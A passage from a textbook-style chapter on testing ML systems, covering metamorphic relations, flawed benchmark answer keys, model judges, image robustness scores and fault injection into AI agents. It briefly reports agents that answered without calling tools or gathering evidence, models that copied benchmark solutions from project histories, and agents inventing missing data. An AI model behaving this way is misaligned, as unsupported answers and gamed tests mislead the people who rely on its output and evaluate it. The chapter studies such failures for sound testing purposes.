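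Invariance and directional tests use metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled text. Minimum functionality tests use labels, but a template supplies them at once for all the sentences it generates.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the tests on three commercial services that rate how positive or negative a text is. Most of the results date from November 2019, and a repeat in April 2020 gave similar ones.

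| Type | Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" should not come out negative | 100% failed | 90.4% | 100% |
| Invariance | Replacing one place name with another in a tweet should not change the rating | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Directional expectation | Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make the rating more positive | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

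These figures are historical, and Ribeiro and colleagues chose to print tests with high failure rates, so the figures indicate weak spots and not overall quality. The tests also reveal failures that are hidden in an average score. BERT, a research model in the same comparison, was right on 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, yet it failed 84.8% of the cases that ended like the one about the plane. The benchmark sentences must usually have contained other clues to the right answer.

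Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether the procedure helps people. The Microsoft team responsible for the service spent about five hours with CheckList, thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many previously unknown bugs, although they already tested the product heavily. In a separate experiment, 18 people had two hours each to find bugs in a model that detects duplicate questions. On average, those without help found 2.2 bugs of at least moderate severity, those given a list of abilities found 5.5, and those also given the template tool found 6.2. The tool raised the number of cases per test from about 5 to about 200, but most of the increase in bugs found appeared with the list alone. Each group had only six people, and the participants rated the severity themselves, although a new rater gave nearly identical totals.

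At least some small models still handle negation poorly. In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) inserted negations into about 200 reviews, and a compact relative of BERT changed its label for only 28.5% of them. However, a rule-based edit can put "not" somewhere that doesn't reverse a review's sentiment, so some of the apparent failures may be correct answers.

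### Half a million tests of language models

Cho and colleagues carried out the largest trial of metamorphic testing on language models. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated metamorphic relations for language tasks, and extracted 191 distinct relations. They implemented 36 of these for four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2.

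On average, the models violated the relations in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. The rates varied far more between relations, from 0% to 80%, than between models. The relation with the 80% rate swaps two things in a one-way relationship, such as a parent and a child, and requires the model's answer to reverse.

The source inputs came from labelled datasets, so Cho and colleagues could compare the two oracles.

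| | Source answer matched the label | Source answer did not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Relation held** | 53% | 27% |
| **Relation violated** | 11% | 10% |

About 37% of the source answers were wrong according to the labels, and the relations flagged only 10 of those 37 percentage points. In most of the rest, the model gave similar wrong answers to both inputs, much like the sine program that always returns zero.

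Cho and colleagues emphasise the 11% of tests in which the relation exposed a problem that the label did not. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit of the relations. When an edit preserves the meaning, the label for the source input also applies to the follow-up input, so a tester with labels could have graded both answers and caught many of the same failures. The edited inputs were useful, but the relation adds most when there are no labels, which is the usual case.

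Three of the researchers then examined a sample of violations by hand and judged about 60% of them to be real failures. The paper gives the sample size as 937 in its introduction and 967 in its results. Multiplying the 60% by the 18% failure rate suggests a real failure rate of about 11% of tests. This estimate is rough because the researchers drew the same number of cases from each combination of model, task and relation, so a relation that the models seldom violated counted as much as one they violated often. The researchers also divided the cases among themselves and reported no measure of how often two of them would have agreed.

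The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was an edit that changed the input too much or too little. One edit, meant to add a harmless spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?", turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not recognise either. Other false alarms came from the small language model that scored how similar two answers were. It often failed to match "unknown" with a longer statement to the same effect. It also treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of Charles II's relation to Charles I, though both are true.

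Repeating the tests removes only some false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran the tests behind all 99,099 violations nine more times, and 62% of the violations recurred in at least six of the ten runs. But real failures and false alarms were about equally likely to recur in all ten (21% and 23%). A false alarm caused by a bad edit can recur because the edit is the same in every run, whereas one caused by the comparison often disappears when the model words its answer differently.

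All three models are old. The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023, and much stronger models have replaced it, so the 18% figure does not describe current assistants. The false alarms are more likely to persist, since they arise mainly from the tester's own edits and comparisons. They may even make up a larger share of reports if better models produce fewer real violations and the edits do not improve.

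### From a violated relation to a defect

A tester who reports a defect after a violation relies on five premises, and each kind of false alarm occurs when one of them is false.

| Premise | What defeats it |
|---|---|
| 1. The edit did what the tester intended | "Capital" became "apitpul", and the question lost its meaning |
| 2. Correct outputs would satisfy the relation for this task and these inputs | A tester replaced "great" with "superb" and required an identical sentiment score, but "superb" is stronger praise |
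| 3. The outputs really do break the relation | The comparison treated "son" and "successor" as a contradiction |
| 4. The edit caused the difference | The model gives varying answers to the unedited input as well |
| 5. The input is one the system has to handle, and the fault is in the model | Users never send such inputs, or the software around the model garbled the text |

The first three premises are enough to show that the outputs cannot all be correct, but they don't explain why. If the fourth premise is false, the model may still be unreliable, but a developer who trains it to ignore extra spaces will be fixing the wrong problem. The fifth premise links a wrong output to a product failure and to a fault in one of the product's parts. It depends on the operational envelope and on a diagnosis that the relation cannot provide.

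Premise 2 is the hardest to check, because people tend to accept a relation once it sounds reasonable. "Synonyms should not change the answer" works for most questions about a passage but fails for a graded sentiment score. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a relation that is too strong causes false alarms and one that is too weak misses important failures. A tester could avoid the problem with "superb" by requiring only that the score not fall, but this weaker relation would also pass a model whose score rose sharply for no good reason.

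### Screening relations before use

Language models can now write metamorphic relations, which makes it easy to produce invalid ones in bulk. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a relation that a language model wrote for Libyaml, a library that reads configuration files. The relation was invalid, so the test reported correct behavior as failures. The researchers asked ChatGPT to repair the test, and it fixed the pattern in the examples they had supplied, which was inputs ending in ">" or "|". Other inputs still caused false alarms.

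Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, screen each relation before anyone runs it. Their models are neural networks that imitate slow physics simulations, for example of a fluid flowing past a cylinder. A relation has to meet four conditions:

- It has a basis in physics or in the software's design.
- The change to the input satisfies the relation's preconditions.
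- The boundaries keep their meaning after the change, and the tester can match the new outputs to the old ones.
- The tolerance for a violation is larger than the measurement's own numerical error.

One candidate relation was that a mirror-image flow should produce a mirror-image prediction. In the evaluation data, the cylinder was 7.2 mm off-centre and the grid points had no exact mirror partners, so even a perfect network could have failed. The network failed all ten cases, but Li and colleagues did not count these as violations of an exact symmetry. They then built symmetrical grids, on which the relation holds exactly, and six trained versions of the network failed all 18 tests. These failures establish the first three premises of the argument far better than the original ten did. However, the symmetrical grids contained no cylinder and were unlike the training data, so the fifth premise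 is still unsettled for anyone who only needs predictions about cylinders.

The fourth condition ruled out another plausible relation, that fluid should not appear from nowhere or vanish. The researchers' measure of violations was clearly above zero even for the reference simulation. They had no basis for setting a tolerance, so they postponed the test.

Meaning has no equivalent of a numerical error bound, so testers of language models screen edited sentences one at a time. Chen and Besenk (2026) did this in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* for small models that classify film reviews, news stories and software bug reports. One automatic filter estimated whether the original and edited texts implied each other, and another rejected edits that made the text much less natural.

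In one setting, Chen and Besenk deleted the word that most influenced a model's rating of a film review. The rating changed for 17.57% of the edited reviews, but the figure fell to 1.71% after filters removed unsuitable edits. A tester who reported the first figure would make the model look about ten times as fragile as one who reported the second.

The second figure isn't accurate either, because the meaning filter makes mistakes. Chen and Besenk asked crowd workers whether edited texts still deserved their original labels. The workers said yes for 179 of the 189 edits that the filter accepted (94.7%), but also for 66 of the 108 that it rejected. The filter therefore discards many usable tests, and possibly real failures with them. It can also be too lenient. In one of the paper's examples, "It provides a fresh perspective" becomes "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The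 edit's scores meet both thresholds, although many readers would say that the verdict on the film has changed.

Premise 1 is easier to check for code models. Asgari and colleagues describe edits, such as renaming a variable or replacing one type of loop with another, that don't change a program's behaviour if made correctly. A tester can often confirm this by compiling and running both versions.

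### Flawed answer keys

Expert-checked answer keys also give wrong verdicts. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a real bug that open-source developers have since fixed. A model reads the bug report and the old code and writes a fix, which is then run against two groups of hidden tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, and the second checks whether the fix broke anything else. To create the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept those that seemed fair.

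OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, some tests required a particular implementation, and others checked functions that the task had not mentioned.

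The 59.4% describes only the audited problems, though The Decoder applies it to the whole benchmark. The audit covered problems that models often failed, where unfair tests would be more common. It found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set, which is still enough to distort a comparison of strong models. If two models solve 78% and 81% of the problems, the three-point gap is much smaller than the share of problems with faulty tests.

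OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks, or roughly 220, are broken. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15 to 24% as unsolvable, in some cases because the tests required a class name that a programmer could only have guessed.

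Broken tasks can raise a model's score as well as limit it. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some tests check so little that a wrong solution passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models had copied solutions from the projects' own histories. In such a case the test correctly passes working code, but the pass is no evidence that the model can fix bugs.

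The audits suggest rechecking an answer key each time the systems improve, covering the items that the best systems fail and a sample of those they pass. Reviewers approved the problems in SWE-bench Verified before strong models had attempted them, and many of the flaws became obvious only when good solutions kept failing.

### Language models as judges

A model judge can grade open-ended answers at any scale, but it is also a learned component that makes errors, and the tester has to measure these before trusting its verdicts. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, a simple model judge compared answers, and 31% of the false alarms in question answering came from its failure to match "unknown" with a similar reply.

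The SWE-bench Pro audit lets us compare more capable judges with experts. OpenAI first had AI agents investigate the tasks, inspecting files and running tests as needed, and five engineers then reviewed each flagged task. NeuronFeed reports that the engineers judged 9.4% of tasks to have tests with too little coverage, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. This was the largest gap for any type of flaw, so it makes the agents look worse than they were overall. But accepting a test that lets bad work through is a serious mistake for a judge.

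Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If an expert and a judge each pass 90% of answers, they will agree on 82% by chance, even if the judge never reads the answers. Researchers therefore often report kappa, the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A judge that agrees with the expert on 90% of these answers has a kappa of only 0.44. People also disagree with each other. Crowd workers in Chen and Besenk's study had a kappa of 0.50 when they judged whether edited texts were fluent and whether the texts kept their labels. If experts disagree that much about a task, a tester cannot expect a judge to match all of them, and the grading instructions probably need work first.

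A judge should also differ from the system it grades, since a model may fail to detect its own errors. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to write many of the edited inputs and then tested Hermes 2 on them, and they acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. Chen and Besenk mention a similar risk when language models both write the edits and verify them.

Agreement on one task is a poor guide to another, so a team that wants to use a judge has to test it on its own outputs. Experts can grade a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include answers that the judge passed, because a review of reported failures alone reveals the false alarms and none of the misses. The two shares, *a* and *m*, then let the team correct the failure rate that the judge reports:

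true rate = (reported rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *m*).

With the earlier figures, this turns the reported 8.75% back into 5%. The correction's accuracy depends on the sample. If the team estimates *a* from 100 good answers and the judge wrongly fails five of them, the real value of *a* could easily be 2% or 10%, and at 10% the formula gives a negative failure rate. The team also needs a new sample whenever it changes the judge, the grading instructions or the system under test, since any of these can change how often the judge is wrong.

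## Robustness: how behaviour holds up when conditions change

A tester with a trustworthy oracle can compare a system's behaviour under ordinary and altered conditions. A perturbation is a controlled change to an input or to the operating conditions, such as adding fog to a photograph or delaying a tool's reply. Robustness is the degree to which behaviour stays acceptable under a stated set of perturbations.

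Testers can check a claim that a classifier is robust only after they state the perturbations, their strength, and an acceptance rule, such as "the classifier misreads at most 15% of road signs in fog with 100 metres of visibility". Otherwise, two testers can reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

Accuracy is the share of ordinary test cases that a model gets right. Reliability concerns how often a system fails in use, where each condition occurs at its natural frequency. A system that reads signs perfectly in fog can still be unreliable in a city without fog if it confuses two common signs in sunshine.

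### Average and worst cases

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate everyday damage to images from deliberate attack. They define corruption robustness as accuracy averaged over a set *C* of corruptions, each weighted by roughly how often it occurs:

corruption robustness = E over *c* in *C* of [P(*f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*)].

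Here *f* is the classifier, *x* an image, *y* its correct label and *c*(*x*) the corrupted image. An attacker instead looks for a small change that fools this particular classifier, so adversarial robustness is accuracy under the most harmful change within a fixed limit.

A classifier's average and worst-case accuracy can differ greatly. If one in every 1,000 possible small changes to each photograph causes a wrong label, the classifier is 99.9% accurate on average and 0% accurate in the worst case. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for testing programs that learned to act by trial and error, treats random noise as a special type of attack because both expose sensitivity to particular inputs. This approach works for finding weaknesses but not for estimating failure rates, because random noise would produce the harmful change once in 1,000 tries, while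 a successful attacker could use it every time.

### When measures disagree

Model A is wrong on 5% of ordinary cases and 17% of stressed ones. Model B is wrong on 12% and 19%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error rate | 5% | 12% | A |
| Error rate under stress | 17% | 19% | A |
| Increase in error rate | 12 points | 7 points | B |
| Error rate multiplied by | 3.4 | 1.6 | B |
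| Share of accuracy kept | 87% | 92% | B |

A makes fewer mistakes in both conditions, so it will make fewer in any mixture of the two. A is the better choice for an owner who loses the same amount from every mistake. B's smaller decline matters if conditions may become harsher than those tested. If both error rates kept rising in a straight line, B would make fewer mistakes than A beyond 1.4 times the tested stress, but two measurements per model are too few to tell whether they would.

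Measures of decline also make weak models look robust. A model that is wrong on 90% of cases both with and without stress shows no decline. Only model A passes an acceptance rule that limits the error rate under stress to 18%, while only model B passes one that limits the increase in error rate to 10 percentage points. Testers should publish the error rates with and without stress, since readers can calculate the other measures from them.

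Some robustness measures don't depend on whether the classifier's answers are correct. Hendrycks and Dietterich's flip probability is the chance that a classifier changes its answer between neighbouring frames of a slowly changing image, such as one that shifts sideways one pixel at a time. Frequent flips are a bad sign, but a low flip probability doesn't show that a classifier is accurate, because one that gives every image the same label never flips.

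### ImageNet-C

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to compare image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to its validation photographs, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions. Developers should not train a network on these corruptions, because the test is meant to show how the network handles unfamiliar damage.

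The score compares each network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, because some corruptions are much harder than others. The tester measures the network's error rate *E* for corruption *c* at each severity *s*, adds up the five error rates and divides by AlexNet's total:

CE(*c*) = Σₛ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σₛ *E*ᴬˡᵉˣᴺᵉᵗ(*s*, *c*).

For example, if a network misclassifies 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 55% of foggy images at the five levels, its total is 170. If AlexNet's total is 340, the network's corruption error for fog is 50%. The average corruption error over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

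| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | CE, brightness | CE, glass blur | CE, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% | 97% | 103% | 134% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 68% | 98% | 94% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 57% | 89% | 77% |

SqueezeNet was slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images and slightly worse on corrupted ones, mostly because of JPEG compression. ResNet-50 made 55% as many mistakes as AlexNet on clean images, but its mean corruption error (mCE) was 77% of AlexNet's, so it lost much of its advantage on corrupted images.

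Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculated a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error rate before dividing:

relative CE(*c*) = Σₛ [*E*(*s*, *c*) − *E*(clean)] / Σₛ [*E*ᴬˡᵉˣᴺᵉᵗ(*s*, *c*) − *E*ᴬˡᵉˣᴺᵉᵗ(clean)].

On this measure they found negligible improvement from AlexNet to the ResNet family, and one of their captions even describes a decline. This is the same disagreement as between models A and B, but with real networks. Newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer mistakes on all images.

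Dividing by AlexNet's total gives extra weight to mistakes on corruptions that AlexNet handled well. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports a plain average of the error rates beside the mCE. It adds that researchers had used slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C, so small gaps between scores from different papers may mean little.

All these scores are old and don't describe today's vision models. The test is also harder to interpret now because the corrupted images have been public since 2019, and developers who train on pictures from the web may not know whether their training data includes these images or similar ones.

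A score on ImageNet-C doesn't show how a model copes with real fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich argue that their corruptions are diverse enough for progress on them to indicate general robustness. Some of the earlier work they cite gives reason for doubt, since networks fine-tuned on one type of blur did not learn to handle other types. If robustness doesn't carry over from one artificial blur to another, it may not carry over to natural changes either. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but software that adds fog to a finished photograph has no record of distance. Real fog also changes the scene, because drivers switch on their headlights. The synthetic test is useful for finding weak spots with little effort, but a team that expects fog should also collect photographs in fog.

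### Equal test scores, unequal robustness

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same program on the same data produce different models. With the classifier that learned to tell bears from dogs, one run might produce a network that relies mainly on the animals' shape, and another a network that relies mainly on snow. If every bear in the test photographs stands in snow and no dog does, both networks can get the same score, even though they will disagree about a dog in snow.

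In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues reported that models from one training pipeline scored equally on the test set but behaved differently under stress tests. They called this underspecification, meaning that the data and the test score do not determine which of many apparently equal models the training will produce.

The result of a stress test applies to one set of weights. A team that retrains its model has to repeat the test, even if it changed only the random starting point. Someone who claims that a training method improves robustness needs to compare several models from each method, because a single pair may differ by chance. A team can also exploit underspecification by training several models and keeping the most robust one, as long as it checks that model on perturbations that played no part in the choice.

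### Reworded and reformatted requests

People phrase the same request in many ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this matters for agents built on 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and work with files, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in another benchmark, τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues left out the remaining 24, in which other researchers had found mistakes.

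GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. In a separate test, the researchers changed the format of the data. They renamed fields in the tools' replies, for instance, and turned "14:00:00" into "2:00 PM". In a third test, they made tool calls fail. The robustness score for each test is the share of ordinary accuracy that the agent keeps, with a maximum of 1:

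*R* = min(accuracy under perturbation / ordinary accuracy, 1).

Most models scored close to the maximum both when formats changed and when calls failed. Their scores varied much more under rewording, and the latest models generally showed only modest improvement. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but still have trouble with changes in wording.

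Some of the loss may come from rewordings that changed the task. In one published example, a question about "the most recent census data available" became a request for "recent census data", which an older census could also satisfy. The cap on the score also adds a small bias. With 26 tasks, one extra failure lowers accuracy by almost four points. An agent unaffected by rewording will sometimes do slightly worse by chance and sometimes slightly better, but because of the cap, only the worse results change its score.

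*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) tested small edits on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since replaced by newer models. The inputs were 50 chat messages for sentiment analysis and 50 yes-or-no questions, edited with synonyms, typos, rephrasing, negation and other changes. Each type of edit had its own metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should respond to the edit. The pass rate was the share of edited inputs on which the model behaved as expected. The tests exposed various language problems in the models.

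The negation test shows how easily a tester can blame the model for a bad perturbation. The original question is whether it would be common to find a penguin in Miami, and the edited version changes "common" to "not uncommon". The formal rule requires the opposite answer, but "not uncommon" means roughly "common", so a model that correctly answers no both times would fail. The samples are also small. A model that passes 45 of 50 cases has a 90% pass rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%.

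Together, the two studies are decent evidence that wording still affects some models, but they don't reliably show how much. A team can get a better estimate for its own product by screening the rewordings and repeating the original wording, as in any metamorphic test.

### Injecting faults into agents

An agent depends on tools and services that sometimes break. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for testers to wait for them. Testers can instead *inject* faults, which means introducing them on purpose. Software engineers have long injected faults into conventional services. In chaos engineering, as *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes it, they state a hypothesis about how a live system will withstand a fault, inject the fault and observe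 what happens. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, for example, shuts down servers at random to check that the system replaces them automatically.

In published results, faults lower agents' scores by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. Much of this variation comes from how many faults reach the agent, how long they last and whether the agent can notice them.

The fault test by Rabanser and colleagues was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. Their software selects 20% of calls for a fault, but the published pseudocode retries each one up to three times before the agent sees the result. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases. If the experiment ran as the pseudocode describes, the agent received a fault on about 2% of its calls, and an agent that made ten calls had roughly a one-in-five chance of meeting any fault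 at all. The rewording test, by contrast, changed every task. The surprising gap between the results for technical faults and for rewording may largely reflect how much more often agents encountered rewording.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used much heavier fault injection. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools. The researchers placed a program between the agents and the tools that could delay, drop or alter a tool's reply, or replace it with an error message. They based the mix of faults on 14,829 failure reports, which a language model identified in 57,240 discussion threads about 1,774 publicly available tool servers. About 91% of the faults in the mix are permanent, meaning that they affect every later matching call once they start.

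Under these faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The comparison runs used the same intermediate program with its faults switched off, so the program's presence alone doesn't explain the drop. Agents still finished more than 90% of the runs, so counting only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the drop in performance.

Even a better agent might not have avoided all of the 60% drop. If the only weather service is permanently down, no agent can look up the weather, and the best response is to say so. To judge an agent, a tester needs to know how well a competent person would score with the same broken tools. The scoring can also reward the wrong behaviour. In 17 of the 450 runs with fault injection switched on, the agent avoided any faults by calling no tools and gave a plausible answer without evidence from them. Altogether, 55 runs, including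 these 17, encountered no fault, and excluding them increases the drop from 60% to 67%.

Faults that look like normal data seem harder to handle than explicit errors. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations with 12 types of fault, ten cases each. Configurations passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 cases when a tool failed to run properly and 4.8 when it returned poor data. An error message is a clear sign that something went wrong, but an agent can catch a wrong exchange rate only by checking the figure against something else. With ten cases per type, the individual results are rough, but all five configurations did worse on poor data.

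Tan, Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they altered the replies that an agent receives from its language model, rather than from its tools. Their tool, AgentChaos (2026), alters the replies at the level of HTTP, the protocol that carries the messages, so the agent's own code stays the same. Its 65 fault configurations include server errors, timeouts, empty replies and replies cut off at 30% of their length. Agents often detected a crash and tried again, but a truncated reply could look complete, and truncation caused the largest losses.

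This table lists the average drop in first-attempt success rate, in percentage points, on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The columns are agent systems and the rows are the language models behind them.

| Language model | EvoMAC | AutoGen | MAD | MapCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | 19.4 | 24.2 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 18.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.9 | 15.4 | 17.7 | 46.5 |
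| Seed-1.8 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 46.8 |

In the table, the order of the systems changes with the model. EvoMAC loses least with Claude and second most with each of the other three models. Only MapCoder keeps the same place, last, with all four. These results don't support the strong claim on the project's website that the order is the same for all four models, and that the design of the agent therefore determines robustness and the model does not.

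MapCoder passes work along a fixed pipeline, and there is independent evidence that this design is weak. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) injected faults into systems of several agents and found that designs with a feedback loop neutralised over 40% of the faults that caused a linear workflow to collapse. This makes sense because a pipeline has no later step that returns to an earlier mistake. The paper also found that stronger models did not uniformly improve robustness. Among designs that check their own work, the differences are small and depend on the model.

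### Accelerated testing

Manufacturers cannot wait ten years to learn whether a component lasts ten years, so they test it under harsher conditions and calculate backwards. For a failure that heat speeds up, engineers often use the Arrhenius equation. The acceleration factor between a normal temperature *T*₁ and a test temperature *T*₂, both in kelvin, is

AF = exp[(*E*ₐ/*k*)(1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)],

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *E*ₐ is the activation energy, which describes how strongly the failure depends on heat. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a part ages about 78 times as fast at 125 °C as at 55 °C. A six-week test then stands in for about nine years of use.

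Pan and colleagues carry the idea over to artificial intelligence, following a 2023 paper by Hong and colleagues that distinguishes three forms.

**Testing with more use** means running many more tasks than users would in the same time. A failure that happens on average once in 1,000 independent tasks has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000. This kind of test distorts the conditions least, but the tasks have to vary as real ones do, because sending one request 3,000 times mostly measures how the model handles that request.

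Testers can make inputs harsher by adding errors or hostile changes, or by using an unusual balance of categories. Pan and colleagues summarise a laboratory test in which researchers attacked an image classifier at planned strengths and retrained it during the test. The researchers counted any wrong label as a failure if the attack was within a stated family and strength. Accuracy fell and then recovered with retraining, so the test produced a curve of accuracy over time. A single score would have depended on when the researchers stopped.

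Testers can make the environment harsher while keeping the task the same, for example with bad weather, altered data formats or broken tools. Gross and colleagues use a simulated spacecraft that has learned to land on a planet. Their tool can change the gravity, add wind or add noise to the altitude readings. If gravity doubles, the craft should fire its engine harder, and the tester can check this metamorphic relation.

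### Varying several conditions at once

A team that changes one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when two conditions change together. For example, a hypothetical sign-reading model might fail only when it is both dark and raining.

| | Dry | Wet |
|---|---|---|
| **Day** | 2% wrong | 5% wrong |
| **Night** | 4% wrong | 20% wrong |

Rain alone adds three points to the error rate and darkness alone adds two, so a tester who tried each separately would expect about 7% on a wet night. The actual rate is 20%. The extra 13 points are an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Perhaps wet roads reflect headlights into the camera. With error rates *E* for each combination, the interaction is

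*E*(wet night) − *E*(wet day) − *E*(dry night) + *E*(dry day) = 20 − 5 − 4 + 2 = 13 points.

A full factorial experiment tests every combination, so it can measure all such interactions. The number of combinations grows quickly, and ten factors with two levels each already require 1,024. A fractional design runs a planned subset, but it can't distinguish some effects from each other, and the team has to decide in advance which interactions it can ignore. Pan and colleagues recommend two other designs when factors may interact. A space-filling design spreads the tests evenly over continuous ranges, such as brightness and rainfall. A mixture design varies proportions that must add up to 100%, such as the shares of different categories in the data. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs, altered tasks and injected tool faults in one benchmark, which most earlier agent benchmarks did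 not. How many combinations a team has to cover is a question of test adequacy.

Iannillo and colleagues ran every combination of two language models, three agent programs, three fault conditions, 25 tasks and three random seeds, for a total of 1,350 runs. The models were the smaller and larger versions of gpt-oss, with about 20 and 120 billion weights. One of the researchers' main questions was whether a larger model loses less when tools fail, and they found no sign that it does. The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score. It also finished 91.1% of the runs with faults, against 95.6% for the smaller one, although the confidence interval for the gap (−0.2 to 9.3 points) just includes zero.

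That result covers only two models from one family, so it doesn't establish that size never helps. The large number of runs adds less support than it seems to, because they all come from the same 25 tasks. The researchers are also appropriately cautious about the differences between the agent programs, which they call suggestive evidence that how a program handles errors matters more than the size of the model.

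### From stress to ordinary use

The Arrhenius calculation works only if heat speeds up the same process that would eventually destroy the part in normal use. If the casing melts at 125 °C, engineers can't use the test to predict slow corrosion at 55 °C. They can examine the broken parts to see which process caused the failure. No comparable law connects the strength of a perturbation to a language model's failure rate in use, so testers have no general formula for calculating that rate from test results.

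Harsh tests can also hide differences that matter in ordinary use. According to the AgentChaos website, when a fault affected every call to the language model, even the sturdier agent systems collapsed and the gap between designs disappeared. A buyer who compared them only under that condition would conclude that the design doesn't matter, though it might matter a great deal when faults are occasional.

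Stress results can still contribute to an estimate for ordinary use if the tester knows how common each condition is. The overall failure rate is

P(failure) = Σ P(condition) × P(failure | condition).

If an agent fails on 8% of tasks when its tools work and 60% when one is down, and tools are down for 1% of tasks, its overall failure rate is 0.99 × 8% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 8.5%. A stress test that simulated an outage on every task would give 60%. Stress tests can measure the failure rate under each condition, but only records from actual use can show how often each condition occurs. The calculation also assumes that simulated outages resemble real ones. If real outages happen mostly at busy times, when customers also send more complicated requests, the 60% may be too low.

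Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that they do not have those frequencies. Their mix of faults reflects how often each kind appears among reported failures, not how often tools fail. People are also more likely to report a fault that keeps recurring than one that vanishes, so permanent faults are probably overrepresented. The researchers call the mix a stress profile for this reason. To support it, they cite a study of 18 space missions in which 61.4% of software faults were of a kind that engineers can reproduce reliably. That is also a majority, but well below the 91% share of permanent faults in their mix.

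Pan and colleagues make the same point about recent agent studies in general, most of which use simulated tasks or invented faults that need checking against field observations before anyone uses them to estimate failure rates. A team can start this check during testing by running each perturbation at several strengths, as ImageNet-C does, and reading the traces. If an agent invents missing data after one truncated reply and also after ten, the harsher test has probably exaggerated a real weakness. If it instead runs out of time after ten, the team has found a different failure and must decide whether ten truncated replies in a row could happen to a customer.

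## Test adequacy: when a system has been tested enough

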